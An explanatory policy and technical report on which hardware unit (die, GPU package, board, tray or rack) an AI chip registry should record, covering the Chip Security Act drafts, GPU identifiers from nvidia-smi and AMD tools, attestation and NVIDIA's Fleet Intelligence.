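# Choosing the unit of registration for AI compute hardware

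## The hardware from die to rack, and what a registry records

A registry of AI chips lists the specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models, and records who owns each one and where it is. Governments want such a registry mainly so they can detect when export-restricted processors are diverted and know who has enough processors to train a very large model. Whoever draws up the registry has to decide early on which physical object counts as "a chip".

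People in the trade use the word "chip" for several things. An engineer in a chip factory may mean a bare piece of silicon, a buyer usually means the sealed component that contains the silicon, and a customs officer may well mean a plug-in card or a whole server. The term "GPU" (graphics processing unit), which refers to the most common kind of AI chip, is hardly more precise. NVIDIA, the American company that designs most GPUs, sells a rack containing 72 of them and advertises the 72 together as "a single, massive GPU".

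### What a registry is for

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) included an international AI chip registry among the policy options in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by researchers at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and other institutions. They proposed that policymakers require chip producers, sellers and resellers to report every transfer of an AI chip to a ledger, which auditors would use to detect diverted chips and decide who is liable. They cited two 2023 works for the idea, including *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In later comments on export controls, CNAS (2024) paired the registry with random inspections.

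Smuggling is the immediate concern. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A registry looks like a feasible remedy mainly because so few factories can make the hardware. If those factories report all their output, a regulator starts with a full count, and Sastry and colleagues think it would be hard to build a secret plant for untraced "ghost chips" of comparable quality. The regulator then adds an entry for each new unit, updates the holder when it is sold, and closes the entry when it is scrapped. The open entries should match the hardware that inspectors find.

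An article in the magazine Asterisk describes a registry that would pair each advanced chip's unique number with the name of its owner. Manufacturers already put this number on the chip, and it is relatively hard to remove. The registry's keeper would record each change of ownership and track damaged and retired chips. For export control, an entry would also need the chip's location, because officials want to know whether the hardware is still in the country for which they licensed it.

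The same article compares a chip registry with existing registries for cars, company shares and fissile material, of which cars are the most useful comparison here. A car can get a new engine and doors and legally remain the same car, because everyone accepts that the chassis number identifies the vehicle. AI hardware has no agreed equivalent of the chassis number. Sastry and colleagues define "AI chips" as high-end chips for AI work in data centres, which describes a market but doesn't specify which physical object to register. Legal definitions of covered products serve a different purpose, which is to decide what needs a licence. The survey suggests adding a physical identifier to each chip during production, but describes how to do this cheaply and without harming the chip as an open question.

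In December 2026 such a registry is still a proposal, though some parts of it are starting to appear. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that Congress is negotiating as part of the annual defence bill, would require some way to verify whether exported chips have gone to forbidden destinations. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a draft that allows "periodic on-site audits or inventories" among the methods. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool lets customers prove the identity and location of their GPUs, and it covers more than 100,000 of them. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that NVIDIA will make the tool compulsory for cloud firms outside the US that rent out its hardware.

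Anyone taking an inventory must first decide what counts as one item, and knowing how the hardware fits together helps them decide.

### From wafer to rack

Manufacture begins with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon, usually 30 centimetres across. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, builds many copies of the same circuit design side by side on the wafer, layer by layer. A saw or laser then cuts the wafer into pieces, each called a **die**. The foundry for the most advanced AI chips is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan. NVIDIA designs its chips but owns no foundry.

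The machines that print the circuits can expose only about 850 square millimetres at a time, which limits the size of an ordinary die. Designers build bigger processors from two or more dies that work together inside one component. A die designed for this is called a **chiplet**. In NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, announced in 2024, each GPU has two large compute dies, and the connection between them is fast enough that programmers can treat the pair as one processor.

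A data centre cannot use a bare die, because the die has no practical way to draw power or exchange data. The **package** supplies these connections. It is a sealed part that holds one or more dies and, in AI processors, usually several stacks of **high-bandwidth memory** (HBM). Each stack is a pile of memory dies, and the packaging firm mounts the stacks right beside the compute dies so that data travels only millimetres. The dies and stacks sit on the interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring. The interposer sits on a larger base with an array of solder balls underneath. Buyers normally call this package a GPU, and "GPU" below means the package.

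Several companies help make a packaged AI chip. The memory comes from specialist makers, chiefly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and either the foundry or a separate assembly-and-test firm does the packaging. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an export rule in force since 19 November, already addresses chip fabricators and chip packagers separately. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), a law firm's note on the rule, distinguishes both from the companies that design the chips. This division matters to a registry because the choice of unit determines which company files the first report. If the unit is the die, the foundry must file, at a stage when some dies will still fail their tests and never reach a customer. If the unit is the package, the packager can file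 once the part works.

A **board** is a circuit board with one or more packages soldered to it, along with the components that regulate their power. Some boards are cards that plug into an ordinary server, and others are modules that fasten onto a larger board. In NVIDIA's GB200 line, the board is the "Superchip", which, according to NVIDIA, joins two Blackwell GPUs to one Grace CPU (a general-purpose processor) through a link that carries 900 gigabytes a second. "Chip" can therefore also mean a board with three packages on it. Contract electronics manufacturers usually assemble the boards.

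A **server** is a chassis that runs as one computer and holds one or more boards. In the newest racks it is a flat tray that slides into the frame. *Hardware*, a chapter of NVIDIA's manual for its own version of the GB200 rack, describes the compute tray as an enclosure that holds compute boards and some accessory boards and runs an operating system. One tray contains two Grace CPUs, four Blackwell GPUs, four network adapters, two more processors for storage and management traffic, and five solid-state drives. Server makers such as GIGABYTE, Dell and Supermicro assemble these machines and sell them under their own names.

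For most of the history of data centres, a rack was a steel frame in which unrelated servers shared power and floor space. A **rack-scale system** is a rack that a manufacturer sells and an operator runs as one machine. The best-known example is NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72. Copper cabling at the back of the rack connects its compute trays to trays of switches, so that any of the 72 GPUs can exchange data with any other over NVLink, NVIDIA's own high-speed connection. The rack draws about 120 kilowatts and, according to TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like*, weighs 1.36 tonnes. NVIDIA's user guide defines "the system" as the whole rack-scale product, even though 18 separate computers run inside it.

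Operators also join racks together. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes an installation of eight such racks, or 576 GPUs. An installation of that size is closer to a site than to a part, so a registry would more naturally treat it as the location of registered hardware.

The form in which chips are sold changes along the supply chain. Companies that design AI chips often do not sell to the final user; Tavenner describes a route through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller. The server manufacturer may receive packages or boards, while the distributor receives complete servers or racks. A registry built on transfer reports has to follow the same chips through these changes, or it will lose track of a GPU when it is installed in a server tray.

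### One rack, counted at five levels

A single GB200 NVL72 shows how far the choice of unit changes the size of a registry.

| Unit of registration | Entries for one rack | Where the count comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Compute die | 144 | two in each GPU package |
| GPU package | 72 | four in each compute tray |
| Board (Superchip) | 36 | two GPU packages on each |
| Compute tray (server) | 18 | two Superchips in each |
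| Rack-scale system | 1 | the product as sold |

NVIDIA lists 18 compute trays with four GPUs each, for a total of 72 GPU packages. Each package contains two Blackwell dies, for a total of 144 dies. The "72" in the product's name is therefore the number of packages, although NVIDIA has not named every later rack this way. For a fleet of 100,000 GPUs in racks of this type, the registry would need 200,000 entries by die, 50,000 by board, 25,000 by tray, or just under 1,400 by rack.

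Two of the rows are less certain than they look. The count of 36 boards treats each Superchip as one board. This is consistent with GIGABYTE's *DLB2-CB1*, a data sheet for that company's version of the rack, which lists 36 Grace CPUs and 72 GPUs. However, NVIDIA's manual describes trays with "one or two compute boards". Someone who registers boards would therefore need the manufacturer's parts list for each model, because the number of GPUs on a board is not standard across the industry.

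The 72 GPUs do not always fill one rack. NVIDIA's *Understanding Your Grace-Blackwell Systems* describes a second layout, NVL36x2, which splits them between two racks with nine taller compute trays each. The numbers of trays, packages and dies stay the same, but a registry would record two entries if its rules define a rack by its frame, and one if they define it by the hardware that works together.

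The table also omits many other chips. The same rack contains 36 Grace CPUs, 72 network adapters, 36 of the storage and management processors, and 18 switch chips, two in each of nine switch trays. Each GPU package also holds memory stacks; GIGABYTE lists up to 13.5 terabytes of HBM for the rack, or about 192 gigabytes per package. All of these are chips in an ordinary sense. A registry of AI computing power can reasonably omit separate entries for most of them, but its rules must define "die" as a compute die of the GPU, or two honest operators with identical racks will file different totals.

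The successor, the GB300 NVL72, has newer GPUs in the same arrangement of 36 CPUs, 72 GPUs and nine switch trays, according to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*.

### Which parts come apart

A registry entry is valid only as long as the object it describes stays intact, and the connections between some levels of hardware are much easier to undo than others.

A die is permanently joined to its package. Thousands of microscopic solder bumps connect the die to the interposer, and the packager fills the gaps around them with a resin that hardens. A laboratory can grind or etch a package open to study the silicon inside, but removing a working die and reusing it in another package is not commercially practical.

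Solder also holds the package to the board, but specialists can undo this joint. A technician with a rework station heats the area until the solder melts, lifts the package off, cleans the contacts, fits new solder balls and solders the package to a different board. The job takes expensive equipment and practice, and a large package can warp or crack in the heat. Data-centre staff therefore do not attempt it beside the rack, but a repair workshop can do it, and a smuggler can hire one.

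The higher levels of the hardware are designed to be taken apart. Screws and connectors hold a board in its server. Liquid cooling makes removal slower, because a technician must first detach the metal cold plates from the CPUs and GPUs, but the work needs no soldering. Trays are even easier to remove from the rack. TechRadar describes handles on the switch trays and, at the back of the rack, "blind-mate" fittings for power, coolant and data, which have enough play to line up by themselves as a tray slides in. An operator can therefore replace every tray in an NVL72, one at a time, and still have a rack with the original serial number on its frame, whereas the two dies in each GPU stay together until they are scrapped.

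## Deciding what the registry must answer

Suppose an operator replaces one compute tray in an NVL72 and sells the old tray to a reseller. Nothing changes in a registry of racks, because the operator still has one rack at the same address and is still responsible for it, even though four GPUs have left the building. If the registry tracked GPUs instead, the operator would have to file four transfers, even if the tray had only gone to a sister company nearby.

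Which registry is better depends on what its users want to find out. Governments that talk about registering chips want to answer at least four questions: how much computing power exists, who holds it, where a particular item went, and who is accountable for it. A unit of registration that suits one of these questions can be nearly useless for another, though people tend to treat the questions as one.

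### Four questions

A regulator can find out how much compute exists by adding up the registry's entries. It has little need to tell individual GPUs apart, provided that it counts each one exactly once and each entry stands for a known amount of computing. Racks and servers are poor units for this because the number of GPUs in them varies. "One server" can mean a tray with four GPUs or an older chassis with eight, and one rack can hold 72 GPUs or, in the split NVL36x2 layout, 36. A registry of racks can still give a correct total if every entry also states the model and number of GPUs, but the total then depends on the GPU count, which an inspector has to check anyway. A government that wanted only a world total might not need individual entries and could instead use production figures from the few companies that make the hardware.

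To find out who holds the compute, the regulator needs the same total divided among owners. The registry could keep a balance for each owner, as a bank does, recording how many GPUs of each model the owner has at each site, without serial numbers. But the same hardware could then be counted toward two balances. A company expecting an inspection could borrow a neighbour's trays for the week, and an inspector who visited the two sites at different times and only counted GPUs would find the right number at both. The unit of registration also needs to have a single owner. If a landlord owns the rack frame and a tenant owns the trays, an entry for the whole rack would have two owners.

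Tracing a particular item is much more demanding. Say a customs officer finds a crate of GPUs and wants to know who first bought them. The officer needs an identifier that the smuggler could not leave behind, so the unit must be no larger than the smallest thing that smugglers move. A server's serial number is enough while they move whole servers, but it doesn't help once someone removes the boards and ships them separately.

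Location verification, or checking remotely where a chip is, serves the same purpose. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, assesses how workable and cost-effective it would be as an enforcement tool. In the version that uses network pings, the GPU itself has to signal its location, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A regulator with a registry of racks would therefore receive locations for GPUs, and would need another list to match each GPU to its rack.

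Answerability requires that somebody have a legal duty to report a sale or a loss and face a penalty for failing to. That duty should attach to an object the holder can recognise and keep track of. Data-centre managers never see the dies inside their GPUs, and nobody can lose a die without losing the package around it, so a duty to report missing dies would add nothing to a duty to report missing packages. Larger units, such as servers and racks, suit this duty well because each usually has a line in the company's accounts and a person in charge of it.

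### Seven tests for a unit

From these questions follow seven tests for any candidate unit.

| Test | What must be true | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | No two objects have the same identifier, across all makers and years | Totals and tracing |
| Hard to move to another object | Nobody can cheaply transfer the identifier from one object to another | Tracing, and catching borrowed hardware |
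| Unchanged by ordinary repair | After a routine repair, the entry still describes the hardware | Holdings and answerability |
| Readable by an inspector | A visitor can read the identifier without damaging the hardware or stopping work for long | Holdings |
| Readable remotely | The hardware can report its identifier over a network | Tracing |
| Cheap at the number of entries implied | Holders and regulators can afford to file, check and correct every entry | Answerability |
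| Proportional to computing power | Twice as many entries means twice as much compute, or a published figure converts one to the other | Totals |

A unit passes the repair test if its registry entry is still true after a repair. The number on a rack's frame outlasts any repair, but an entry that also lists the rack's 72 GPUs becomes false as soon as a technician swaps one tray. An entry for a smaller unit stays correct for as long as the part exists, but every swap means closing one entry and opening another.

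An identifier that can be read remotely isn't necessarily hard to move to another device, because software can easily report a false number. Attestation, in which the device signs its response with a secret key stored inside it, gives a regulator much better evidence.

A hardware count can be proportional to computing capacity only within one model, since a new GPU may do several times the work of an old one. A registry therefore needs a performance figure for each model. Export officials already use total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The November 2026 remote-access rule also uses TPP for its threshold.

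One drawback of extra entries is that they lead to more mistakes. If clerks get one entry in a thousand wrong, a registry of packages covering 100,000 GPUs would contain about 100 false entries, which an inspector could not easily tell from 100 stolen GPUs. A registry of racks would contain only one or two, though each could hide 72 GPUs.

No level of the hardware fully passes all seven tests, so the regulator has to choose which failures to accept. Cost is probably the easiest to work around, because companies can automate their filings. An identifier that anyone can move is much worse, because the regulator would have a record of the labels but know little about the hardware they are attached to.

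### The control entries behind the US texts

US lawmakers have taken their definition of a chip from export controls. The two most relevant entries are on the Commerce Control List, the government's list of goods whose export may need a licence. Entry 3A090 covers advanced integrated circuits, identified by their TPP, alone or together with their performance per square millimetre of silicon. Entry 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain such a circuit.

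This pair works well for licensing. An exporter can't escape the rules by soldering a controlled GPU to a board, because the board then falls under 4A090. But 4A090 applies however many controlled circuits are inside, so a card with one GPU and a rack with 72 fall under the same entry. The term "integrated circuit" is also ambiguous. Engineers use it for both a single die and a finished package with several dies, and US export rules recognise "multichip" integrated circuits alongside single-die ones.

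### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the nearest thing to a legal basis for a US registry. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May of that year, defines a "covered integrated circuit product" as an integrated circuit under 3A090, a computer or other product under 4A090, or an item under a handful of related and successor entries. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act*, Representative Bill Huizenga's companion bill, uses the same definition. Both bills would let the Secretary of Commerce keep a record of these products with the "location and current end-user of each such product". That record would amount to a registry, although keeping it is optional and neither bill defines "end-user". A cloud company that owns a GPU and a customer who rents it could each claim to be the end-user or deny it.

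Huizenga offered a longer version as an amendment to the House defence bill in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) retains the record but narrows the definition. Commerce would have to keep revising the definition so that it covers only products "designed or marketed for datacenter use". The amendment also excludes central processing units and network switch chips. The Grace CPUs and switch chips in an NVL72 would therefore not count as separate items, which would keep many unnecessary entries out of the registry.

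The definition still doesn't specify which object to register. A GPU package, the Superchip board that carries it, the tray around the board and the complete rack can each meet it. Under a literal reading, one NVL72 counts as 127 covered products: 72 packages, 36 boards, 18 trays and the rack itself. A sensible official would not record all of them, but could defend recording any one level.

The official would most likely record whatever the exporter shipped, because exporters classify goods in the form they ship. The same 72 GPUs would then produce 72 entries if shipped to a server maker as loose packages, 36 as boards, and one as a finished rack. Nobody could add up these entries without knowing what each one contained. The record would also stop matching the hardware whenever the hardware changed form. If the foreign buyer of a rack later sold a single tray within the same country, that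 sale would be a transfer of a covered product, but the record would have no entry for the tray.

Commerce could close this gap without going back to Congress. Under the June text, it would have 210 days from enactment to report on possible security mechanisms, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to issue the final rule. A sentence in that rule could name the part to be registered and require exporters of larger products to list the registered parts inside. Without that sentence, exporters will in effect choose the unit of registration by how they pack their goods.

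Other clauses limit which units would work. The amendment could not require a location mechanism that involves physical changes to hardware, so at least at first the government would depend on identifiers that manufacturers already provide. It also would not apply to products inside the United States, so a record built on it could follow exported GPUs but would omit American data centres and could not show how much compute exists.

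The June text improves on the original by widening the duty to supply information. In 2025 the sponsors placed that duty on holders of export licences and other authorisations. The amendment extends it to anyone involved in the design, manufacture, sale, distribution or physical security of an exported product, among others. This matters if the unit of registration is small, because to follow a GPU from package to board to server, Commerce would have to ask each company in the chain which numbers went into which product, and an exporter at the end may know only the last of them. Foundries that make other companies' designs would be exempt from the duty to provide security mechanisms, but the information clause has no such exemption.

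The sponsors also made the record less dependent on checking individual chips. The 2025 bill would have required location verification on every covered product before export, within 180 days of enactment. The amendment accepts on-site audits or inventories, pings, or periodic statements by a trusted company that all its products "are accounted for". Pings work only with hardware that can respond. Inspectors can inventory anything with a readable label, even whole racks, and a company can base its statement on any unit it chooses.

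Rehman, who examined the version the House committee passed in March, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a holder could move incriminating hardware before the auditors arrived. If the registry listed GPU serial numbers, auditors could catch a company that had filled its racks with borrowed trays, but only surprise visits could catch one that had trucked out extra GPUs the night before.

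As of early December 2026, the Act is close to passing but is not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026) by a vote of 42–0 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). By mid-July, sources expected the Senate's defence bill to include it as well, according to a news item republished by Senator Jim Banks' office (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed and cites a Bloomberg report that Congress could release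 the text within days.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, was more cautious that week. He put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65%, in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). The final wording could differ from the June text, so anyone relying on the definition should check it again. Legislators may well continue to leave the unit open, though. Another bill before the U.S. Congress also begins its definition of a covered integrated circuit with "an integrated circuit, computer, or other product".

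### Registry designs compared by unit

The research proposals come closer to naming a unit than the bills do, but they mostly specify only a "chip". Sastry and colleagues suggest a physical identifier for each chip, which rules out a registry of racks but could still mean registering the die, the package or perhaps the card. The Asterisk article relies on the maker's existing number, which is more practical, but the unit then depends on which number a drafter picks, since a die and the board it ends up on can carry different ones.

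A registry could also begin with data centres. Each owner would declare its sites and list the chips at each one. Or it could begin with shipments, recording the seller, buyer, model, quantity and destination of each, and add individual chips later.

| Text or design | What one entry stands for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sastry and colleagues | An AI chip, updated at each transfer | Whether a chip is a die, a package or a card |
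| Asterisk article | An advanced chip, under its maker's number | Which number, where parts carry several |
| U.S. Senate bill | A covered circuit, computer or other product | Which of several nested products |
| U.S. House of Representatives amendment | The same, for data-centre products only | The same, unless Commerce settles it by rule |
| Owners and sites together | A data centre, with its chips listed or counted beneath it | How to record chips outside any declared site |
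| Shipments first | A consignment | How to match chips to old consignments later |

Registering chips and data centres together works well for recording holdings and establishing who is answerable for them, because it gives an inspector an address, a responsible company and an expected chip count. It works least well for hardware in a warehouse, on a lorry or in a repair shop, which is where smugglers are most likely to divert GPUs. To trace those GPUs, the registry needs an entry for each chip that is independent of the site and can stay open while the chip has no data centre.

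Starting with shipments is quick because sellers already produce invoices and customs papers with most of the necessary facts. However, a consignment no longer exists as a unit once the buyer unpacks it. If a distributor splits 1,000 GPUs among three customers, the original entry no longer describes anything an inspector could visit. Officials can later turn shipment entries into entries for individual GPUs by merging files, provided sellers list the serial numbers in every consignment from the start. If sellers record only quantities, somebody will have to visit the data centres and read the serial numbers from hardware that is already running.

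### How much detail to collect

Companies have fair reasons to prefer a coarse unit. A firm that registers racks files far fewer entries than one that registers packages, and it doesn't have to correct them after most repairs. The sponsors of the June amendment addressed costs by letting Commerce waive the requirements if they put an undue burden on American competitiveness and foreign products without such requirements were selling in sufficient volume. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip makers' trade body, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said they could implement them. That dispute is about tracking, though, and a registry of GPU numbers without pings would require much less of the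 hardware.

Registering racks instead of individual GPUs would conceal little about a company's capacity, because anyone who learns that it has 1,389 NVL72 racks at one address can multiply by 72 to get the number of GPUs. Registering each GPU would also reveal movements and repairs and, if the GPUs respond to pings, perhaps when each one is switched on. A record of who has which chips, and where, would interest competitors, thieves and foreign intelligence services, and the June amendment directs Commerce to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it develops enhanced mechanisms. A regulator could keep capacity confidential more effectively by restricting who can read the record, or by publishing only national totals, than by registering racks.

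The main argument for registering small units is that officials can combine them later. They can produce a rack entry from 72 GPU entries and a note of which rack the GPUs belong to, but they can't work out from a rack entry alone which GPUs were inside it last year. The manufacturer can supply the identifying numbers most cheaply at the factory, before the parts disperse.

The law can preserve much of the saving from coarse units by separating the records a company files from the records it keeps. Under the June amendment, a company that wants to rely on periodic statements would already have to show continuous control over the operation, repair and disposal of its products, and it could hardly confirm that every GPU was accounted for without its own list. It could file totals by site and model and keep the detailed list for inspectors. To stop the company from rewriting the list before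 a visit, the regulator could require it to deposit a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the list that would no longer match if anyone altered an entry.

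## Finding the identifiers the hardware already carries

An operator can fill in most of a list of GPUs with one command, `nvidia-smi -q`. The nvidia-smi program comes with NVIDIA's driver, the software through which a server's operating system controls its GPUs. The command prints about a dozen identifiers for each GPU, along with other data such as temperatures and error counts. Programmers can get the same values through NVML, the library that nvidia-smi uses. Some of the identifiers have misleading names, and one can change whenever the server restarts.

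### What one GPU reports

NVIDIA's nvidia-smi manual defines each field in a line or two, and NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) adds some detail about where the values come from. "Board memory" in the table is the InfoROM, a small store on the board that keeps its contents without power.

| Field | What it identifies | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Board serial number | One board | Apparently board memory; also on a printed label |
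| GPU UUID | One GPU | NVIDIA doesn't say |
| Per-device identifier (PDI) | One GPU | NVIDIA doesn't say |
| Board ID | One board, until the next restart | The driver assigns it |
| Board part number | A model of board | Board memory |
| GPU part number | A model of GPU | NVIDIA doesn't say |
| FRU part number | A model of field-replaceable unit | NVIDIA doesn't say |
| Chassis serial number | In an NVL72, apparently the rack | NVIDIA doesn't say |
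| Slot number, tray index | A tray's position in the rack | NVIDIA doesn't say |
| Host ID | One computer within a slot | NVIDIA doesn't say |
| Module ID | A GPU's position within one computer | NVIDIA doesn't say |
| Fabric GUID | One GPU on the network that links GPUs | The hardware around the GPU |

The board serial number is the most convenient identifier for an inspector, who can compare the number on the screen with the one printed on the board. But GPUs on the same board can share it, so NVIDIA now discourages programmers from using it to look up a GPU. The lookup returns an error on a board with two GPUs. Each Superchip in an NVL72 has two GPUs, so the 72 GPUs in the rack might report only 36 serial numbers, and a clerk who deleted the apparent duplicates would halve the operator's declared compute.

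Some products report no serial number. A contributor to the NVIDIA forum thread *Nvidia gpu serial numbers* looked through output that people had posted online and found that GeForce boards, NVIDIA's consumer line, always gave "N/A". Most of these boards would stay out of a US registry anyway, because the June amendment covers only data-centre products.

The UUID (universally unique identifier) identifies the GPU, not its board. It is a string of hexadecimal digits in five parts, and NVIDIA describes it as globally unique and immutable. No label shows it, so a customs officer can't read it without installing the board in a working server. A registry that uses UUIDs therefore also needs to record each board's serial number, so that the officer can look up the entry from the label.

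UUIDs can also inflate a count. NVIDIA lets operators split one GPU into as many as seven smaller virtual ones, and the software gives each its own UUID for as long as it exists. The registry's rules should exclude these virtual GPUs so that one GPU isn't counted as seven. A count can also be too low, because an operator can tell the driver to ignore a GPU that is physically present, so an inspector should also run the command that lists excluded GPUs.

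The per-device identifier is a 64-bit number that NVIDIA guarantees to be unique, and NVML can read it on GPUs from the Pascal generation (2016) onwards. NVIDIA doesn't explain in these manuals how this number relates to the UUID or to the ECID burned into each die.

Whether the UUID and the PDI reliably identify a package depends on where the hardware stores them. If they are in fuses, which are links in the silicon that a factory can set only once, they stay with the package. If they are in board memory, a workshop that solders the package onto a different board leaves them behind, and anyone who learns to rewrite the memory can change them. The word "immutable" suggests fuses. A regulator could check by paying a workshop to move one package to a new board and reading the identifiers before and after, or NVIDIA could disclose where they are stored.

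The "board ID" is the easiest field to misuse because its name sounds permanent. The driver assigns this value, and NVIDIA doesn't guarantee that it or the GPU's index (its place in the server's numbered list) will stay the same after a restart. The GPU's PCI bus address can also change when someone moves the card. If a registration form asks for a "board ID", some honest operators will enter a number that may no longer identify the board a week later. The form should ask for the "board serial number" instead.

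A part number identifies a model, so thousands of GPUs can have the same one. A registry still needs part numbers because an official would use them to look up each model's TPP.

The remaining fields describe where a GPU sits, and NVML provides most of them only on Blackwell or newer hardware. The slot number counts every slot in the rack, including those that hold switches, while the tray index counts only compute slots. In an NVL72, the chassis serial number most likely belongs to the whole rack, although "chassis" often means a single server. The manual places the slot in a chassis, and NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2026) describes the same value as a slot "in the rack". A registry should confirm with the manufacturer what the chassis serial number covers on each model.

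### A label, a reported number and a signed answer

An inspector can learn a GPU's identity from a printed label, from a number that software reports, or from an answer that the GPU signs.

An inspector can read a label without powering on the hardware or relying on the operator's software, so labels work in a warehouse or at a port. They are also the weakest evidence, because anyone with a printer can make another one. If the label is in a liquid-cooled tray, the inspector may have to take the tray out and remove parts to see it.

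An operator can quickly export thousands of numbers reported by software, but they reach the inspector through a computer that the operator controls. NVIDIA's word "immutable" applies only to the value in the hardware, so an administrator could still replace nvidia-smi with a program that prints any number. Comparing reported serial numbers with a sample of labels would catch clerical errors and careless fraud, but not someone who had faked both.

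A signed answer, which a GPU produces through attestation, is much harder to fake, but the GPU must be powered on, working and recent enough to have the feature. Hardware in transit or waiting for repair can't provide one, so a registry will also need labels.

### Attestation, step by step

Attestation uses a pair of keys, which are very large numbers. The GPU signs with its private key, which never leaves the hardware, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

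1. During manufacture, NVIDIA gives the GPU its own private key. In the Hopper generation, the one before Blackwell, the factory burns this key into fuses in the silicon. NVIDIA also issues a certificate, a signed file that ties the public key to that GPU.
2. The checker sends the GPU a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before.
3. The GPU computes short codes from its firmware (its built-in software) and settings. It then signs these codes together with the nonce.
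4. The server's software passes the signed evidence and the certificate to the checker. If the operator alters the evidence on the way, the signature no longer matches.
5. The checker traces the certificate back to NVIDIA's own root certificate and makes sure that NVIDIA hasn't revoked it. With the public key, it then confirms that this GPU signed this nonce.
6. The checker compares the codes with the values NVIDIA publishes for that firmware, and records a pass or a fail.

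NVIDIA's account of the process begins at the third step. It doesn't explain how Blackwell GPUs get their keys, or whether a package with two compute dies has one key or two. Blackwell presumably follows the Hopper method, but a registry that plans to treat the key as an identity should get written confirmation.

NVIDIA built the check mainly to detect tampering. A pass shows that a GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware, but a registry must also identify which GPU it is. The certificate can establish this if the registry recorded it when the GPU was first registered. NVIDIA's description doesn't specify whether the signed evidence includes the UUID. If the UUID is not included, dishonest software could present one GPU's valid signature with another GPU's UUID. The registry could prevent this by storing a cryptographic hash of each GPU's certificate.

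The regulator should also choose the nonce. In the GPU-only check that Intel offers through its Trust Authority service, the client software generates the nonce. That is fine for a customer checking a GPU it rents, but a company under inspection that chose its own nonces could collect a year's worth of signed answers, sell the GPU and hand over one answer each month.

A fresh nonce doesn't prove where the GPU is, because an operator can forward it to hardware in another country and send back the reply. But the response time limits how far away that hardware can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the GPU is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the GPU is far away, since congestion and slow processing also cause delays.

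Even an outside checker depends on NVIDIA. Intel's service forwards the evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, verifies the certificate on the reply and copies NVIDIA's result into its own. A government could run its own checking software, but it would still rely on NVIDIA's root certificate and on NVIDIA having issued only one copy of each key.

### AMD and Google

AMD's data-centre GPUs report a similar set of numbers. On Linux, AMD's driver provides a file called `unique_id`, whose value stays with the GPU if it moves to another machine. A separate `serial_number` file gives the serial number read from a memory chip on the board. AMD's management tool, amd-smi, also shows the GPU's own serial number and its position among the modules in a server. Software reports all these numbers, so they deserve the same weight as an NVIDIA UUID. An operator can also set one MI300X to appear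 as eight separate devices.

Google's TPUs, the AI chips it designs for its own data centres, are harder for an outsider to identify. Google mostly rents them out, and a customer's software sees only a chip's type, its number within the job and its coordinates in the network of linked chips. Google can put different hardware in the same position without the customer noticing. Google certainly has better records internally. Its servers contain a security chip called Titan, and Google has described a database of the keys made for each Titan chip. But Titan identifies a server, and Google publishes no equivalent that tells customers which TPU is running their job.

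A law that required "the UUID" of every chip would work for NVIDIA's chips and more or less work for AMD's, but Google would have no obvious number to file. The law could instead require the maker's permanent identifier, and the regulator could publish a list of which field to use for each model.

### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Fleet Intelligence comes closest to a working system for collecting these identifiers across many companies. NVIDIA first presented it as optional software for customers who wanted to monitor their own GPUs. The requirement for foreign cloud firms, which NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026, also gives the tool a role in export enforcement. Some companies may adopt it voluntarily. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes a sales executive at a server supplier with a hub in Malaysia, who said his company would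 promise to install it if that helped get GPU sales approved.

The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends NVIDIA's cloud service a stream of readings on power, temperature, use and faults, along with a description of the machine. NVIDIA's *machineinfo* (2026) lists what the description contains: the server's name, a system UUID, a machine ID, software versions, and records for the processors, memory, disks, network adapters and GPUs. The page doesn't list the fields inside the GPU record, although the agent does use GPU UUIDs to match its readings to the right device. An auditor would need board and chassis serial numbers to match the service's data to labels in the building, so it is worth asking whether the agent collects those too.

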